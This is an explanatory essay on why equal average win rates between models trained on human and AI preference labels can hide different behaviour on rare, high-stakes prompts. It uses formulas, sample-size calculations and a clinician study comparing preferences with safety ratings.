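# Why equal average win rates can hide different behaviour in rare and high-stakes cases

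## Training signals, win rates and what it means to be interchangeable

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements about which of two responses is better. Developers apply it to a model that can already write fluently and follow instructions, to adjust qualities that are hard to specify as rules, such as helpfulness, tone and caution. In a variant, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another language model makes the judgements instead. Both kinds of judgement are training signals, meaning information used during training to indicate which outputs are better.

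A developer who replaces one training signal with another needs evidence that nothing important has changed. To get it, developers often have people or AI judges compare a response from each of the two resulting models and pick the better one. If each model wins about half the time, the developer may treat the two signals as equivalent. That conclusion can be wrong where errors do the most harm, because two models can tie on average and still behave very differently on rare or dangerous requests.

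### The comparison that supported the swap

Anthropic introduced the term RLAIF in its 2022 work on Constitutional AI, which trained a model on a mixture of human and AI judgements. That work left open whether AI judgements alone would do as well as human ones. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), working at Google and Google DeepMind, compared the two directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They used three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers in dialogue, and giving harmless answers in dialogue. For each task they trained one model on human judgements and another on the judgements of PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model much bigger than the ones being trained. Human evaluators then rated the results, with three evaluators per item.

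| Task and measure | RLAIF | RLHF | Starting model | RLAIF against RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: win rate over the starting model | 71% | 73% | – | 50% |
| Helpful dialogue: win rate over the starting model | 63% | 64% | – | 52% |
| Harmless dialogue: share of responses rated harmless | 88% | 76% | 64% | not measured |

Lee and colleagues compared RLAIF and RLHF head to head on summaries and helpful dialogue, and found no statistically significant difference from a 50% win rate. They concluded that RLAIF is a viable alternative to RLHF, and estimated that its labelling costs less than a tenth as much. But they wanted trained human experts to remain the gold standard in medicine, law and employment.

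Lee and colleagues trained separate models for each task, so the models that differed by 12 percentage points on harmlessness were not the ones that tied on preference for summaries and helpfulness. The results do show that replacing human labels with PaLM 2 labels left preference roughly level on those two tasks but changed the harmless rate substantially on the other, in this case in favour of the AI labels. The researchers dropped the head-to-head contest on the harmlessness task because many responses were equally safe and evaluators found it difficult to rank them.

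### From preference labels to a trained model

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the method into three steps. The developer first trains a language model that can follow users' questions. Raters then compare pairs of its responses, and the developer uses their choices to train a second model, the reward model, which can score any response. Finally, the developer trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. During this last step, the language model is called the policy.

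A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a rater, either a person or an AI model, preferred. Liu, Shi and Sun's (2026) statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from a public dataset. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the rater preferred this second answer. The label records that choice, but not the reasons for it or how much worse the other answer was.

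The reward model has to turn many such choices into scores. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of a response winning depends only on the gap between two scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response, $y_l$ the other one and $r$ the score. If the two scores are equal, each response has an even chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring response has about a 73% chance if the gap is 1, and about 95% if it is 3. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' labels as probable as possible.

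The policy then learns to raise its expected score, subject to a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\rho$ is the mix of prompts used in training. The penalty $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the policy's responses differ from those of the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\tau$ sets its weight. The expression is an average over prompts, so a common type of prompt affects the policy more than a rare one.

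RLAIF changes only where the labels come from. Liu and colleagues describe it as replacing the probability that a human prefers one response with the probability that an AI model does. To get this probability, Lee and colleagues gave PaLM 2 the text and two candidate responses, usually asked it to reason about them first, and then measured how likely it was to output "1" or "2" as its choice. They ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results. On summaries, the AI labels agreed with human labels 78% of the time, close to the 73–77% rate at which human raters agree with one another on the same dataset.

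### Noisy raters and biased raters

Much of the appeal of AI labels is their low cost. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs about one dollar or more and an AI label costs less than a cent. He describes RLAIF as a default method in the research literature, though companies still regard good human data as a major technical advantage. His rule of thumb is that AI labels are less noisy than human labels but more biased.

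The distinction matters because collecting more labels averages out raters' random errors but not an error that runs through all the labels. The reward model learns that kind of error as part of what makes a response good. For example, when Lee and colleagues reversed the order of two summaries, PaLM 2 Large still chose the same position 18% of the time, and in 94% of those cases it chose the first. A smaller version did so 56% of the time and nearly always chose the second. The researchers could correct for this bias by averaging over both orders, but only because they knew to look for it.

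Lambert's rule summarises experience, and "low in bias" is relative. Human evaluators may favour length, for instance. Both trained policies wrote longer summaries than the starting model, and when Lee and colleagues adjusted for length, the win rates over that model fell from 71% to 59% for RLAIF and from 73% to 61% for RLHF.

### What a win rate of 50% means

A win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons in which raters prefer one model's response to another's. Where raters may declare a tie, evaluators often count it as half a win, as in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025):

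$$\text{win rate} = \frac{n_{\text{win}} + 0.5\, n_{\text{tie}}}{n_{\text{win}} + n_{\text{tie}} + n_{\text{loss}}}$$

A 50% win rate can come from a hundred ties, if each tie counts as half a win, or from fifty clear wins and fifty clear losses. Some studies hide this difference by not allowing ties. When Lee and colleagues asked evaluators to rank responses, for example, the evaluators had to pick a winner even between two nearly identical summaries.

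The researchers also compared the summaries behind the tied win rates. In many cases the two policies wrote similar summaries. Where they differed, the RLHF policy sometimes invented plausible details, such as an age that wasn't in the post, and the RLAIF policy sometimes wrote run-on sentences or repeated itself. A follow-up on 70 examples found no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence, but that is a small sample for judging occasional errors, and the researchers left the question to later work.

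### The case for the average

The best argument for relying on win rates is a theorem in *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025). The paper sets two conditions that a way of scoring a model must meet to respect the preference data the model was trained on.

They call one condition preference-consistency. If the model and its opponent each give one fixed answer to a single prompt, the model's score must rise with the probability that raters prefer its answer. A measure without this property could give a high score to a model that always produces the worse response.

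The other condition, prevalence-consistency, requires each prompt and answer to count in proportion to how often it occurs. If 90% of prompts concern programming and 10% concern medicine, the overall score must be 0.9 times the programming score plus 0.1 times the medical score. The model's answers and its opponent's answers must also be weighted by how often each is given. A measure that breaks this rule describes some other set of prompts, or a model that answers differently from the real one.

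Zhang and Ranganath prove that only one family of measures meets both conditions:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0}\Big[h\big(P(y \succ y_0 \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $y$ is the model's answer, $y_0$ is the opponent's, and $h$ is any function that rises with the preference probability. If $h$ leaves the probability unchanged, the result is the ordinary win rate. Other common measures, such as a reward model's accuracy on stored pairs of responses, fail one of the two conditions.

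The proof gives developers a good reason to prefer win rates to improvised scores. But the theorem also requires weighting prompts by frequency, which causes trouble when harm is concentrated in a few cases. A rare type of prompt has almost no effect on the result, however serious the consequences of a bad answer. Choosing a different $h$ does not help much, since $h$ acts on how reliably raters prefer one answer to another. A clumsy phrase and a dangerous instruction count equally if raters reject them equally often, and raters may not reject the dangerous one at all. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that clinicians' preferences differed from their safety ratings.

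The theorem leaves room for other tests in two ways. It covers only evaluation from preference data, so it is no argument against measuring harm directly. It also takes the mix of prompts as given. The evaluator chooses that mix, and the proof gives no reason to prefer everyday traffic to a set made up entirely of medical emergencies. Liu and colleagues make a similar distinction in their survey, saying that most RLHF methods optimise average preference and that safety-critical uses may need stronger guarantees.

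### Rare prompts and rare answers

Frequency enters the win rate through the prompts and again through the answers, and a failure can be rare in either way.

OpenAI estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.05% of messages to ChatGPT contain signs of suicidal thinking and about 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It warns that these estimates are uncertain because such conversations are so rare. In a test drawn from ordinary traffic, messages with signs of suicidal thinking would carry about one two-thousandth of the weight in the average. OpenAI therefore supplements measurements of real use with separate tests made up of difficult cases.

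An ordinary prompt can also produce a rare answer. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same question can receive a safe answer many times and then a harmful one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that one sampled answer to it shows a given behaviour. For $n$ prompts with elicitation probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ and one answer to each, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is

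$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i)$$

Suppose every prompt has a one in 10,000 chance of drawing a harmful response. Over 10,000 answers, the chance of at least one harmful response is about 63%. Now suppose one prompt in 10,000 always draws a harmful response and the rest never do. The long-run rate of harm is the same. A test that takes one answer to each of 500 randomly chosen prompts would miss the problem about 95% of the time in either case.

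Rare answers and rare prompts need different remedies, however. Asking the same 500 prompts many more times will eventually expose the rare answers. It will expose a rare prompt only if that prompt is among the 500, so the tester has to write such prompts or search for them. Jones and colleagues therefore use one measure for prompts that routinely elicit a behaviour and another for small probabilities that add up over many prompts. A standard test can miss many of these small probabilities because it takes only one answer to each prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) took 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests and found 6 to 60 times as many requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

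The tail of a model's behaviour consists of its rarest or most harmful behaviours, whether they appear across different prompts or across repeated answers to one prompt.

### Four levels of sameness

When a developer says that two training signals give the same results, the statement can mean at least four things, each more demanding than the one before:

1. The policies trained on them have equal average win rates.
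2. The policies do equally well in every slice, that is, in every defined subset of cases, such as questions about medication doses.
3. No test can tell the raters apart by their labels.
4. The trained policies behave alike, tails included.

Two models can have equal average win rates and still perform differently on particular kinds of prompts. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reports pairs of models on LMArena, a public website where users vote between two models' answers, whose order changes depending on whether the prompt is in English, Polish, Russian or Chinese. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a safety feature that gives the model short notes on warning signs from a user's earlier conversations. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the notes. In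 tests that imitated high-risk situations across several conversations, the company's safety updates, including the notes, improved safe-response performance by 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others. OpenAI was not replacing one training signal with another, and it presents the lack of preference as good news because ordinary conversations had not got worse, but a developer who ran only the everyday comparison would have seen no change.

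Even equal results in every slice would be weak evidence that two raters judge alike, because raters with different habits can train policies that earn the same scores. Something similar happened in the Google experiment. Lee and colleagues tested their reward models on human labels held back from training. On helpful dialogue, the model trained on human labels predicted 76.0% of them correctly and the model trained on AI labels 67.8%, yet the policies finished at 52% to 48%. The test favoured the human-trained reward model, because its training labels came from the same source as the held-back ones, but the gap still suggests that the two signals differed. Simple agreement rates cannot show whether an AI rater is interchangeable with a human one, because human raters often disagree with one another. It is more useful to check whether the AI rater departs from human labels in the same places,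 and in the same direction, as another human would.

Training on raters who seem identical may still produce different policies. If the raters' judgments had the same distribution on every possible pair of responses, training on either rater's judgments would have the same result. But any real comparison covers a limited set of pairs, usually written by the model before training. As the policy changes, it produces responses unlike those the raters saw, and how they would have judged these is unknown.

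Two training signals therefore count as interchangeable only if swapping them changes no behaviour that matters in any slice that matters, including rare and high-stakes cases. Identical behaviour would be too strict a standard, since two training runs on the same labels also differ a little by chance. Before looking at the results, the developer has to decide which behaviours and slices matter and how large a difference is tolerable.

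## How an average win rate hides a difference

An average win rate combines results from many kinds of prompts. Suppose every prompt belongs to exactly one slice, such as programming, travel or medication doses. If slice $s$ makes up a share $q_s$ of the prompts, and model B wins a fraction $w_s$ of its comparisons with model A there (a draw counting as half a win), then B's overall win rate is

$$W = \sum_s q_s w_s, \qquad\text{so}\qquad W - \tfrac12 = \sum_s q_s\left(w_s - \tfrac12\right)$$

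The overall win rate is the average of the win rates on each slice, weighted by the slice's share of the prompts. It can be 50% even when individual slices are well above or below 50%, as long as their weighted differences from 50% cancel out.

The shares depend on who writes the prompts. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 135,634 votes from LMArena and found that about 30% of the prompts concerned software development and AI. They sorted the prompts into 53 topics and ranked the models within each. No Claude model was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis. MiniMax-M1 came 19th overall and first in mathematics.

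### Dilution

Let 0.1% of prompts be high-stakes. Model B loses every comparison on these prompts and wins exactly half of its comparisons on the rest. Its overall win rate is

$$W = 0.001 \times 0 + 0.999 \times 0.5 = 0.4995$$

B loses every comparison on the high-stakes prompts, but its average falls by only 0.05 percentage points. Prompts this rare are a realistic concern. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thinking, which is half the share of high-stakes prompts in this example.

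A standard formula gives the number of comparisons needed to detect such a shift. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, states it as

$$n \approx \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2}{4\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the distance between the true win rate and 50%, $\alpha$ is the accepted risk of a false alarm, and $1-\beta$ is the power, the chance of detecting a real difference. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84. With $\delta = 0.0005$, the formula gives about 7.8 million comparisons, not counting draws.

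Six comparisons on high-stakes prompts are enough to detect a difference if the same model wins all six. If the two models were equally good on these prompts, the chance of that happening would be $2 \times (1/2)^6 = 1/32$, or about 0.03. An evaluator would need to draw about 6,000 prompts at random from everyday traffic to collect six high-stakes ones, but could write six deliberately instead.

The same reasoning applies to milder differences. If the models tie everywhere else, the shift in the average is $q_s$ times the shift in the slice. Since $\delta$ is squared in the formula, detecting the shift in the average takes $1/q_s^2$ times as many comparisons as detecting it in the slice, which is a million times as many for a slice of 0.1%. For example, if B wins a quarter of its comparisons in the slice instead of none, about 31 comparisons in the slice would reveal the difference, but detecting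 it in the average would take about 31 million.

Six losses are strong evidence of a difference, but its size remains uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for B's win rate in the slice runs from 0% to 46%. The evaluator also has to choose the slice before seeing the results, because someone who checks 20 slices should expect about one false alarm at the 5% level. The simplest correction for this would require ten losses in a row. The raters also have to recognise the worse answer, or the slice will look like a tie too.

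Lee proves a related result about how to allocate a fixed number of judgments. If a preference is spread thinly over many kinds of prompts, no plan does substantially better than sampling each kind in proportion to its frequency. If the preference is concentrated in a few kinds, it helps to test every kind briefly and then use the remaining judgments on those that show a difference. A failure confined to high-stakes prompts is an extreme case of concentration. But the first stage takes many judgments when there are many kinds of prompts. By Lee's rule of thumb, 100 kinds would need at least 46 judgments each. The two-stage plan also works only if the high-stakes prompts are classed as a separate kind.

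### Cancellation

Now suppose B wins 50.05% of its comparisons on ordinary prompts, perhaps because its tone is slightly warmer. Since $0.999 \times 0.5005 \approx 0.5$, the overall result is a tie, and even 7.8 million comparisons would not reveal a difference in the average win rate.

In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) measured how much disagreement can cancel out in an overall score. She used 500 coding and mathematics prompts from the Arena-Hard benchmark, kept the answers from two OpenAI models fixed, and changed only the AI judge. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash moved the overall score by 0.18 points on a 100-point scale, but changed the result (win, draw or loss) on 38.3% of the prompts. The share of items on which two systems get different results is called churn, and engineers also use it to compare a model with its compressed version.

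About half of this churn was noise. GPT-4.1's outcome changed on about 19% of prompts when Yorke ran it again with the same instructions three months later. In a later set of repeats, two runs with nothing changed between them differed on 105 prompts. Of these, 56 moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so the score barely changed. Most of the unstable prompts had close results. A repeat changed 43% of the exact draws, but only about 5% of the outcomes with a clear winner.

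The other half appeared when the judge changed. Yorke's prompts were not high-stakes, so the experiment does not show that dangerous errors cancel out. It is directly relevant to replacing one rater with another, because verdicts like these can become preference labels. A developer who looked only at the score would think the two judges were almost identical, then train on labels that differ between the judges for more than a third of the prompts.

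### Loss of size

Each loss also lowers the win rate by the same amount, however serious it is. Suppose B answers 100 questions about medication. It wins 50 comparisons on phrasing, loses 45 on phrasing, and loses five because it recommends a dangerous dose. Its win rate is 50%. Measuring the win rate only on high-stakes questions does not help here, because all 100 questions are already high-stakes.

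If the evaluator gives each dangerous dose a weight of 24 and each difference in phrasing a weight of 1, the result changes:

$$\frac{50}{50 + 45 + 5 \times 24} = \frac{50}{215} \approx 23\%$$

Preference labels cannot supply these weights because, as *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) notes, a vote does not show how strong the preference is. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) concludes that comparisons alone are therefore not enough to identify exactly which response would benefit people most.

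In some evaluations, judges also grade how strongly they prefer an answer. Arena-Hard counts a strong preference as three wins and a slight one as one. This weighting reflects the strength of the judge's preference, which is different from how much harm the other answer could do. Raters can also miss the error altogether. Jung and colleagues found that when one answer to an LMArena mathematics prompt was correct and the other wrong, voters chose the correct one only 74% of the time.

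Medical researchers have asked experts to rate severity. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from 100 realistic requests from doctors for specialist advice. For each case, three physicians rated many possible actions, including how much harm would come from taking a wrong action or omitting a right one. The benchmark weights mild, moderate and severe errors in the ratio 1:8:24. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rate it severe, because the researchers consider such ratings inherently noisy. *IatroBench* (2026), which tests whether models withhold medical help, weights whole scenarios. It gives a weight of 4.0 to the most urgent emergencies, 3.0 to 3.5 to other medication and mental health crises, and 1.0 to control cases in which caution is the right answer.

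Weights for whole slices fit easily into the sum. If $c_s$ is the severity weight of slice $s$, the weighted win rate is

$$W_c = \frac{\sum_s q_s c_s w_s}{\sum_s q_s c_s}$$

Applied to the example of cancellation, where B loses every high-stakes comparison and still ties overall, it gives:

| Weight on the high-stakes slice | B's weighted win rate |
|---|---|
| 1 (no weighting) | 50.0% |
| 4 | 49.9% |
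| 24 | 48.9% |
| 1,000 | 25.0% |

The largest weights in the two medical benchmarks, where serious cases are common, are 4 and 24. Weights of that size barely change the result when serious cases make up one prompt in a thousand. To count as much as all the other prompts together, a slice needs a weight of about $1/q_s$, which is 1,000 here. In a random sample of 10,000 comparisons, about ten would then carry half the total weight, so a few unusual results could determine the score. An evaluator who uses such weights therefore also needs to collect extra prompts from the slice.

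Weighting slices this way gives an ordinary win rate on a different mix of prompts, so it is compatible with Zhang and Ranganath's theorem. People will disagree about the right weights, so it makes sense to check whether a conclusion holds under several choices. *IatroBench* runs a simple version of this check, and three of its hypotheses held both with and without the weights.

### Ties with a common baseline

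Many evaluations compare two models with the same third model, the baseline, instead of comparing the two directly, and treat equal win rates as a tie. In the Google experiment, the baseline for the 71% and 73% win rates was the starting model.

Two models can have the same win rate against a baseline even when raters always prefer one model to the other. Suppose that on half the prompts raters rank A first, B second and the baseline third, and on the other half they rank the baseline first, A second and B third. A and B each beat the baseline half the time, but A beats B on every prompt. The raters are consistent throughout. The win rates are equal because each comparison records only whether an answer ranks above or below the baseline.

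AI judges add inconsistencies of their own. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for prompts on which a judge's choices did not fit any ranking, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, this happened on 4% of prompts when the three models differed clearly in quality and on 8% when they were similar. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, it happened on more than 20% in both cases. Averaging over all prompts removed the complete cycles, but the ranking of 20 models still depended on the choice of baseline. Both judges are old by now, but GPT-4-Turbo's higher rate on similar models is still a concern for a developer replacing a training signal, who usually hopes to end up with two similar models.

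Using a baseline also wastes comparisons. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's o3, a strong model, beat all the other models on about 500 of 750 prompts, and those prompts are no help in ranking the others. With o3 as the baseline, two models got different verdicts on only 45% of prompts on average. The researchers recommend avoiding a baseline when comparing three or fewer models, which includes the usual test of a replaced signal.

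### What a draw means

Whether a rater declares a draw seems to depend more on the query than on how closely matched the models are. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied three public sets of votes, in which 30–40% of the comparisons were draws. They had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 queries. A draw was 1.37 times as likely on very easy queries and 1.35 times as likely on highly objective ones. How close the two models were in overall rating made almost no difference.

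The researchers also found that ignoring draws when they updated the models' ratings improved predictions of later results, including draws, by an average of 0.5–3% depending on the rating system, while discarding the same number of votes at random did not. A draw mostly means that the prompt gave the rater no reason to choose, as when two models both name the capital of France correctly, so it is poor evidence of how the models would handle a difficult question.

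A tie can also mean that both answers are bad. LMArena lets voters choose "both bad", and analysts often count these votes as ties. Two dangerous answers then have the same effect on the win rate as two excellent ones.

Conversely, voters often pick a winner when the two answers are about equally good. Jung and colleagues found over 1,000 LMArena prompts that were just greetings, and voters named a winner in 79% of them. When both answers to a mathematics problem were correct, voters named a winner 56% of the time. The judge's instructions also affect the share of draws, which rose from 18.5% to 43.5% in one of Yorke's set-ups when she told GPT-4.1 to give its verdict without reasoning first.

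Evaluators can recover some of the lost information by reporting wins, draws and losses separately. If raters had declared a draw on every ordinary prompt in the dilution example, a sample of 6,000 prompts would contain about six losses for B and no wins. B's average win rate would still be 49.95%, but a test that excludes the draws would detect the difference.

### What typical evaluations can detect

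Few evaluations are large enough to detect even moderate differences. By the formula above, 500 comparisons with a winner give an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of about 56% or 44%. Smaller differences will be missed more often. If a model lost every comparison on one-eighth of the prompts and won half of the rest, an evaluation of this size would still miss the difference one time in five.

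Lee examined 34 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, LMArena's earlier name, each with at least 200 votes for a winner. Most differences were large, and the median pair needed only 26 judgments for a 90% chance of detecting the difference. But six pairs were within 10 percentage points of an even split, and these typically needed about 500 judgments. MT-Bench, a smaller set of carefully chosen prompts, generally produced clearer preferences, but three of its 15 pairs were also this close and typically needed nearly 1,900.

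Comparisons after a change of training signal are probably in the difficult group, because the developer is trying to reproduce the old model's quality. In Lee's example, a pilot study has 50 judgments and a 56% win rate. Confirming a preference of that size with 90% power would take about 731 judgments, more than most pairs on Chatbot Arena receive. He concludes that an inconclusive result is often due to too few judgments and should not count as evidence that two models are equivalent.

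AI judges are cheaper, but the common benchmarks are still too small. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that detecting a 55% win rate takes 617 informative comparisons, even with a one-sided test and 80% power. With o3 as the baseline, getting that many takes 1,372 prompts, but Arena-Hard has only 750.

### Replacing the average with a better one

One could respond by improving the summary rather than abandoning it, since developers have to choose one model in the end and need some way to combine the results. Jung and colleagues built an interface in which users select the slices they care about and set the weights. This suits a company that knows what its customers ask, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give a medical emergency.

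*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* avoids fixing the weights by preparing for the worst plausible ones. It divides the votes into groups, for example by the language of the prompt. For each group $k$ it builds a table $M^{(k)}$ of margins, where a margin is the share of comparisons that one model wins against another minus the share it loses. It then looks for a lottery, which is a set of probabilities for choosing among several models:

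$$\max_{p}\;\min_{u \,\in\, \mathcal{U}(\rho)}\;\min_{r}\; p^\top M(u)\, r, \qquad M(u) = \sum_k u_k M^{(k)}$$

Here $p$ is the lottery, $r$ is any opposing model or mixture of models, and $u$ contains the groups' shares. The set $\mathcal{U}(\rho)$ includes every mix of groups reachable by moving up to a fraction $\rho$ of the total weight between them. It contains only the shares in the data when $\rho = 0$, and every possible mix when $\rho = 1$, including one made up entirely of the worst-served group.

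On LMArena votes in four language groups, the version without this protection put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model on average. The robust version spread its probability over four models, including DeepSeek R1 and Claude Opus 4. On votes held back for testing, the robust version did better for the worst-served groups and slightly worse for the best-served ones. The method was designed for choosing models, but its worst-case calculation can also be applied to two models trained on different signals.

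Suppose the high-stakes prompts in the cancellation example form their own group. Giving that group more weight reveals the difference that the average hid. B's win rate falls from 50% to 45% if a tenth of the total weight moves to the group, and to zero if all of it does.

Suppose instead that the votes are grouped only by language, and high-stakes prompts are equally common in every language. B then ties in each group, and because the method can only mix the groups it is given, B also ties under every reweighting. In the LMArena data, the prompt's language was the only information available for defining groups. In a second dataset, HUMAINE, the researchers used the raters' ethnic group. Neither grouping separates emergencies from everyday questions, and no grouping can represent a kind of prompt that nobody submitted.

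Small groups cause a further problem. The method's statistical guarantee covers errors in the estimated shares of the groups but treats the margins inside each group as known, so it ignores the uncertainty in a margin based on six votes. Where a group contains no comparisons between two models, the method sets their margin to zero, as if they had tied.

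## Cases where preference and safety came apart

Larger samples and better weights can uncover a difference that dilution or cancellation has hidden, but only if raters prefer the safer answer when they see it. To find out whether they do, researchers need to ask the same person which of two answers is better overall and how safe each one is.

### Clinicians who gave both judgements

*Preferred, Not Safer*, a study from the Swiss university EPFL, uses data from MOOVE, an online platform where clinicians compare answers from two language models without knowing which model wrote which. More than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries made 26,804 comparisons among 13 models. The 9,236 prompts covered 76 specialties and ranged from short questions to full descriptions of a patient's case.

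The clinicians also scored answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including harmlessness and accuracy. A score of −1 means the answer could mislead or leaves out something important, and −2 means it is dangerous or seriously misleading. The researchers count both as failures.

For each comparison, they subtract the rejected answer's score on a criterion from the preferred answer's score:

$$\Delta = s(\text{preferred}) - s(\text{rejected})$$

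The contradiction rate is the share of comparisons in which $\Delta$ is below zero, meaning the clinician preferred the answer with the lower score. The non-informativeness rate is the share in which $\Delta$ is zero or below, so it includes both contradictions and pairs with equal scores. About 5,160 comparisons had the necessary scores for harmlessness and accuracy, and about 3,800 had them for the other two criteria.

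| Criterion | Preferred answer scored higher | Equal scores | Preferred answer scored lower (contradiction rate) | Non-informativeness rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% | 46.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% | 39.0% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% | 45.3% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% | 41.5% |

These results are milder than the paper's title suggests. When a clinician gave two answers different harmlessness scores, the preferred answer was the safer one about 93% of the time. Direct contradictions were rare, occurring in roughly 200 comparisons.

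The equal scores are a bigger problem for anyone who uses preferences to measure safety. In 42% of comparisons, the clinician picked a winner but saw no difference in harmlessness, so the choice must have been based on something else. In 19.8%, the preferred answer had no advantage on any of the available safety criteria. The rates also don't distinguish two safe answers from two dangerous ones.

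The contradiction rate may be too low, because each clinician gave both the preference and the scores. *The State of HUMAINE*, from the research recruitment company Prolific, describes a larger project in which members of the public in the UK and US talk to two models, choose a winner and compare the models on four qualities. A single factor explained 65% of the variation in their ratings. Prolific interprets this as a halo effect, in which a general liking for one model affects all the ratings. If clinicians do the same, safety scores from independent reviewers would contradict the clinicians' preferences more often than the clinicians' own scores do.

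Even with the halo effect, about 17% of the public's votes went against at least one of the voter's own ratings. Those that went against the trust and ethics rating were concentrated in conversations about health, law, relationships and religion.

### What the clinicians were responding to

The EPFL researchers tested how well different features of the answers predict the clinicians' choices. They fitted a separate statistical model to each group of features and measured the fit with McFadden's pseudo-$R^2$:

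$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\ell(\hat\beta)}{\ell_0}$$

Here $\ell(\hat\beta)$ is the log-likelihood of the choices under the fitted model, and $\ell_0$ is their log-likelihood under a model with no features. A value of 0 means the features don't help predict the choices, and 1 means they predict them perfectly. Accuracy and harmlessness scores reached 0.551. Length, clarity and completeness, which the researchers call surface features, reached 0.588. Refusals and advice to seek further care reached only 0.0002, so there is little sign that clinicians were rejecting answers for being cautious.

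The researchers conclude that surface features explain slightly more of the preference than safety does, but the evidence for this is weak. All the features together reached 0.731, far less than the sum of the two main groups, so the two groups overlap in most of what they explain. Completeness is also an odd feature to class as surface in medicine, where an incomplete answer may omit a warning.

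Length is a clearer concern. Preferred answers were longer on average, and long answers failed on harmlessness about twice as often as short ones (49.7% against 22.6%). A model's preference score correlated with its accuracy at 0.62 among short answers but only 0.01 among long ones. Difficult cases may explain some of this, since they draw both longer answers and more errors. Both failure rates are higher than any single model's overall rate in the same paper, so the difference between them is more informative than their absolute values. Longer answers aren't always preferred, and in Prolific's data they were slightly less likely to win.

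### Similar preference, different failure rates

The study's main table gives results for 12 of the models. The preference scores below are Bradley-Terry estimates, so clinicians were more likely to prefer answers from models with higher scores.

| Model | Preference score | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures | Tested on heart-trace images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% | No |
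| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% | No |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% | No |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | 12.3% | No |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.23 | 14.9% | 26.3% | Yes |
| Pixtral Large | 0.15 | 15.7% | 30.9% | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.02 | 15.6% | 37.5% | Yes |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.01 | 9.2% | 6.3% | No |
| Qwen-VL Max | −0.08 | 17.7% | 42.0% | Yes |
| Llama 3.3 70B Meditron | −0.25 | 14.8% | 0.0% | No |
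| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% | No |
| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% | Yes |

The first two rows resemble what a developer might see after replacing a training signal and finding that the new model ties with the old one. GPT-OSS scored 0.82 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.73, so GPT-OSS should win about 52% of their comparisons under the Bradley-Terry formula. A head-to-head test would need nearly 3,900 comparisons to detect an advantage that small. Yet clinicians rated 18.0% of GPT-OSS's answers as failures on harmlessness, compared with 7.2% of Gemini's.

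Claude 3.7 Sonnet and MedGemma are even closer on preference, but their accuracy failure rates are 37.5% and 6.3%. The rates in the table are hard to compare because the models did not all see the same cases. Each specialty chose models that suited its own work, and Claude, unlike MedGemma, had to interpret images of heart traces. The five models with image tasks have the five highest accuracy failure rates in the table, so much of the gap probably comes from the tasks. Images can't explain the gap between GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but a different mix of text questions might.

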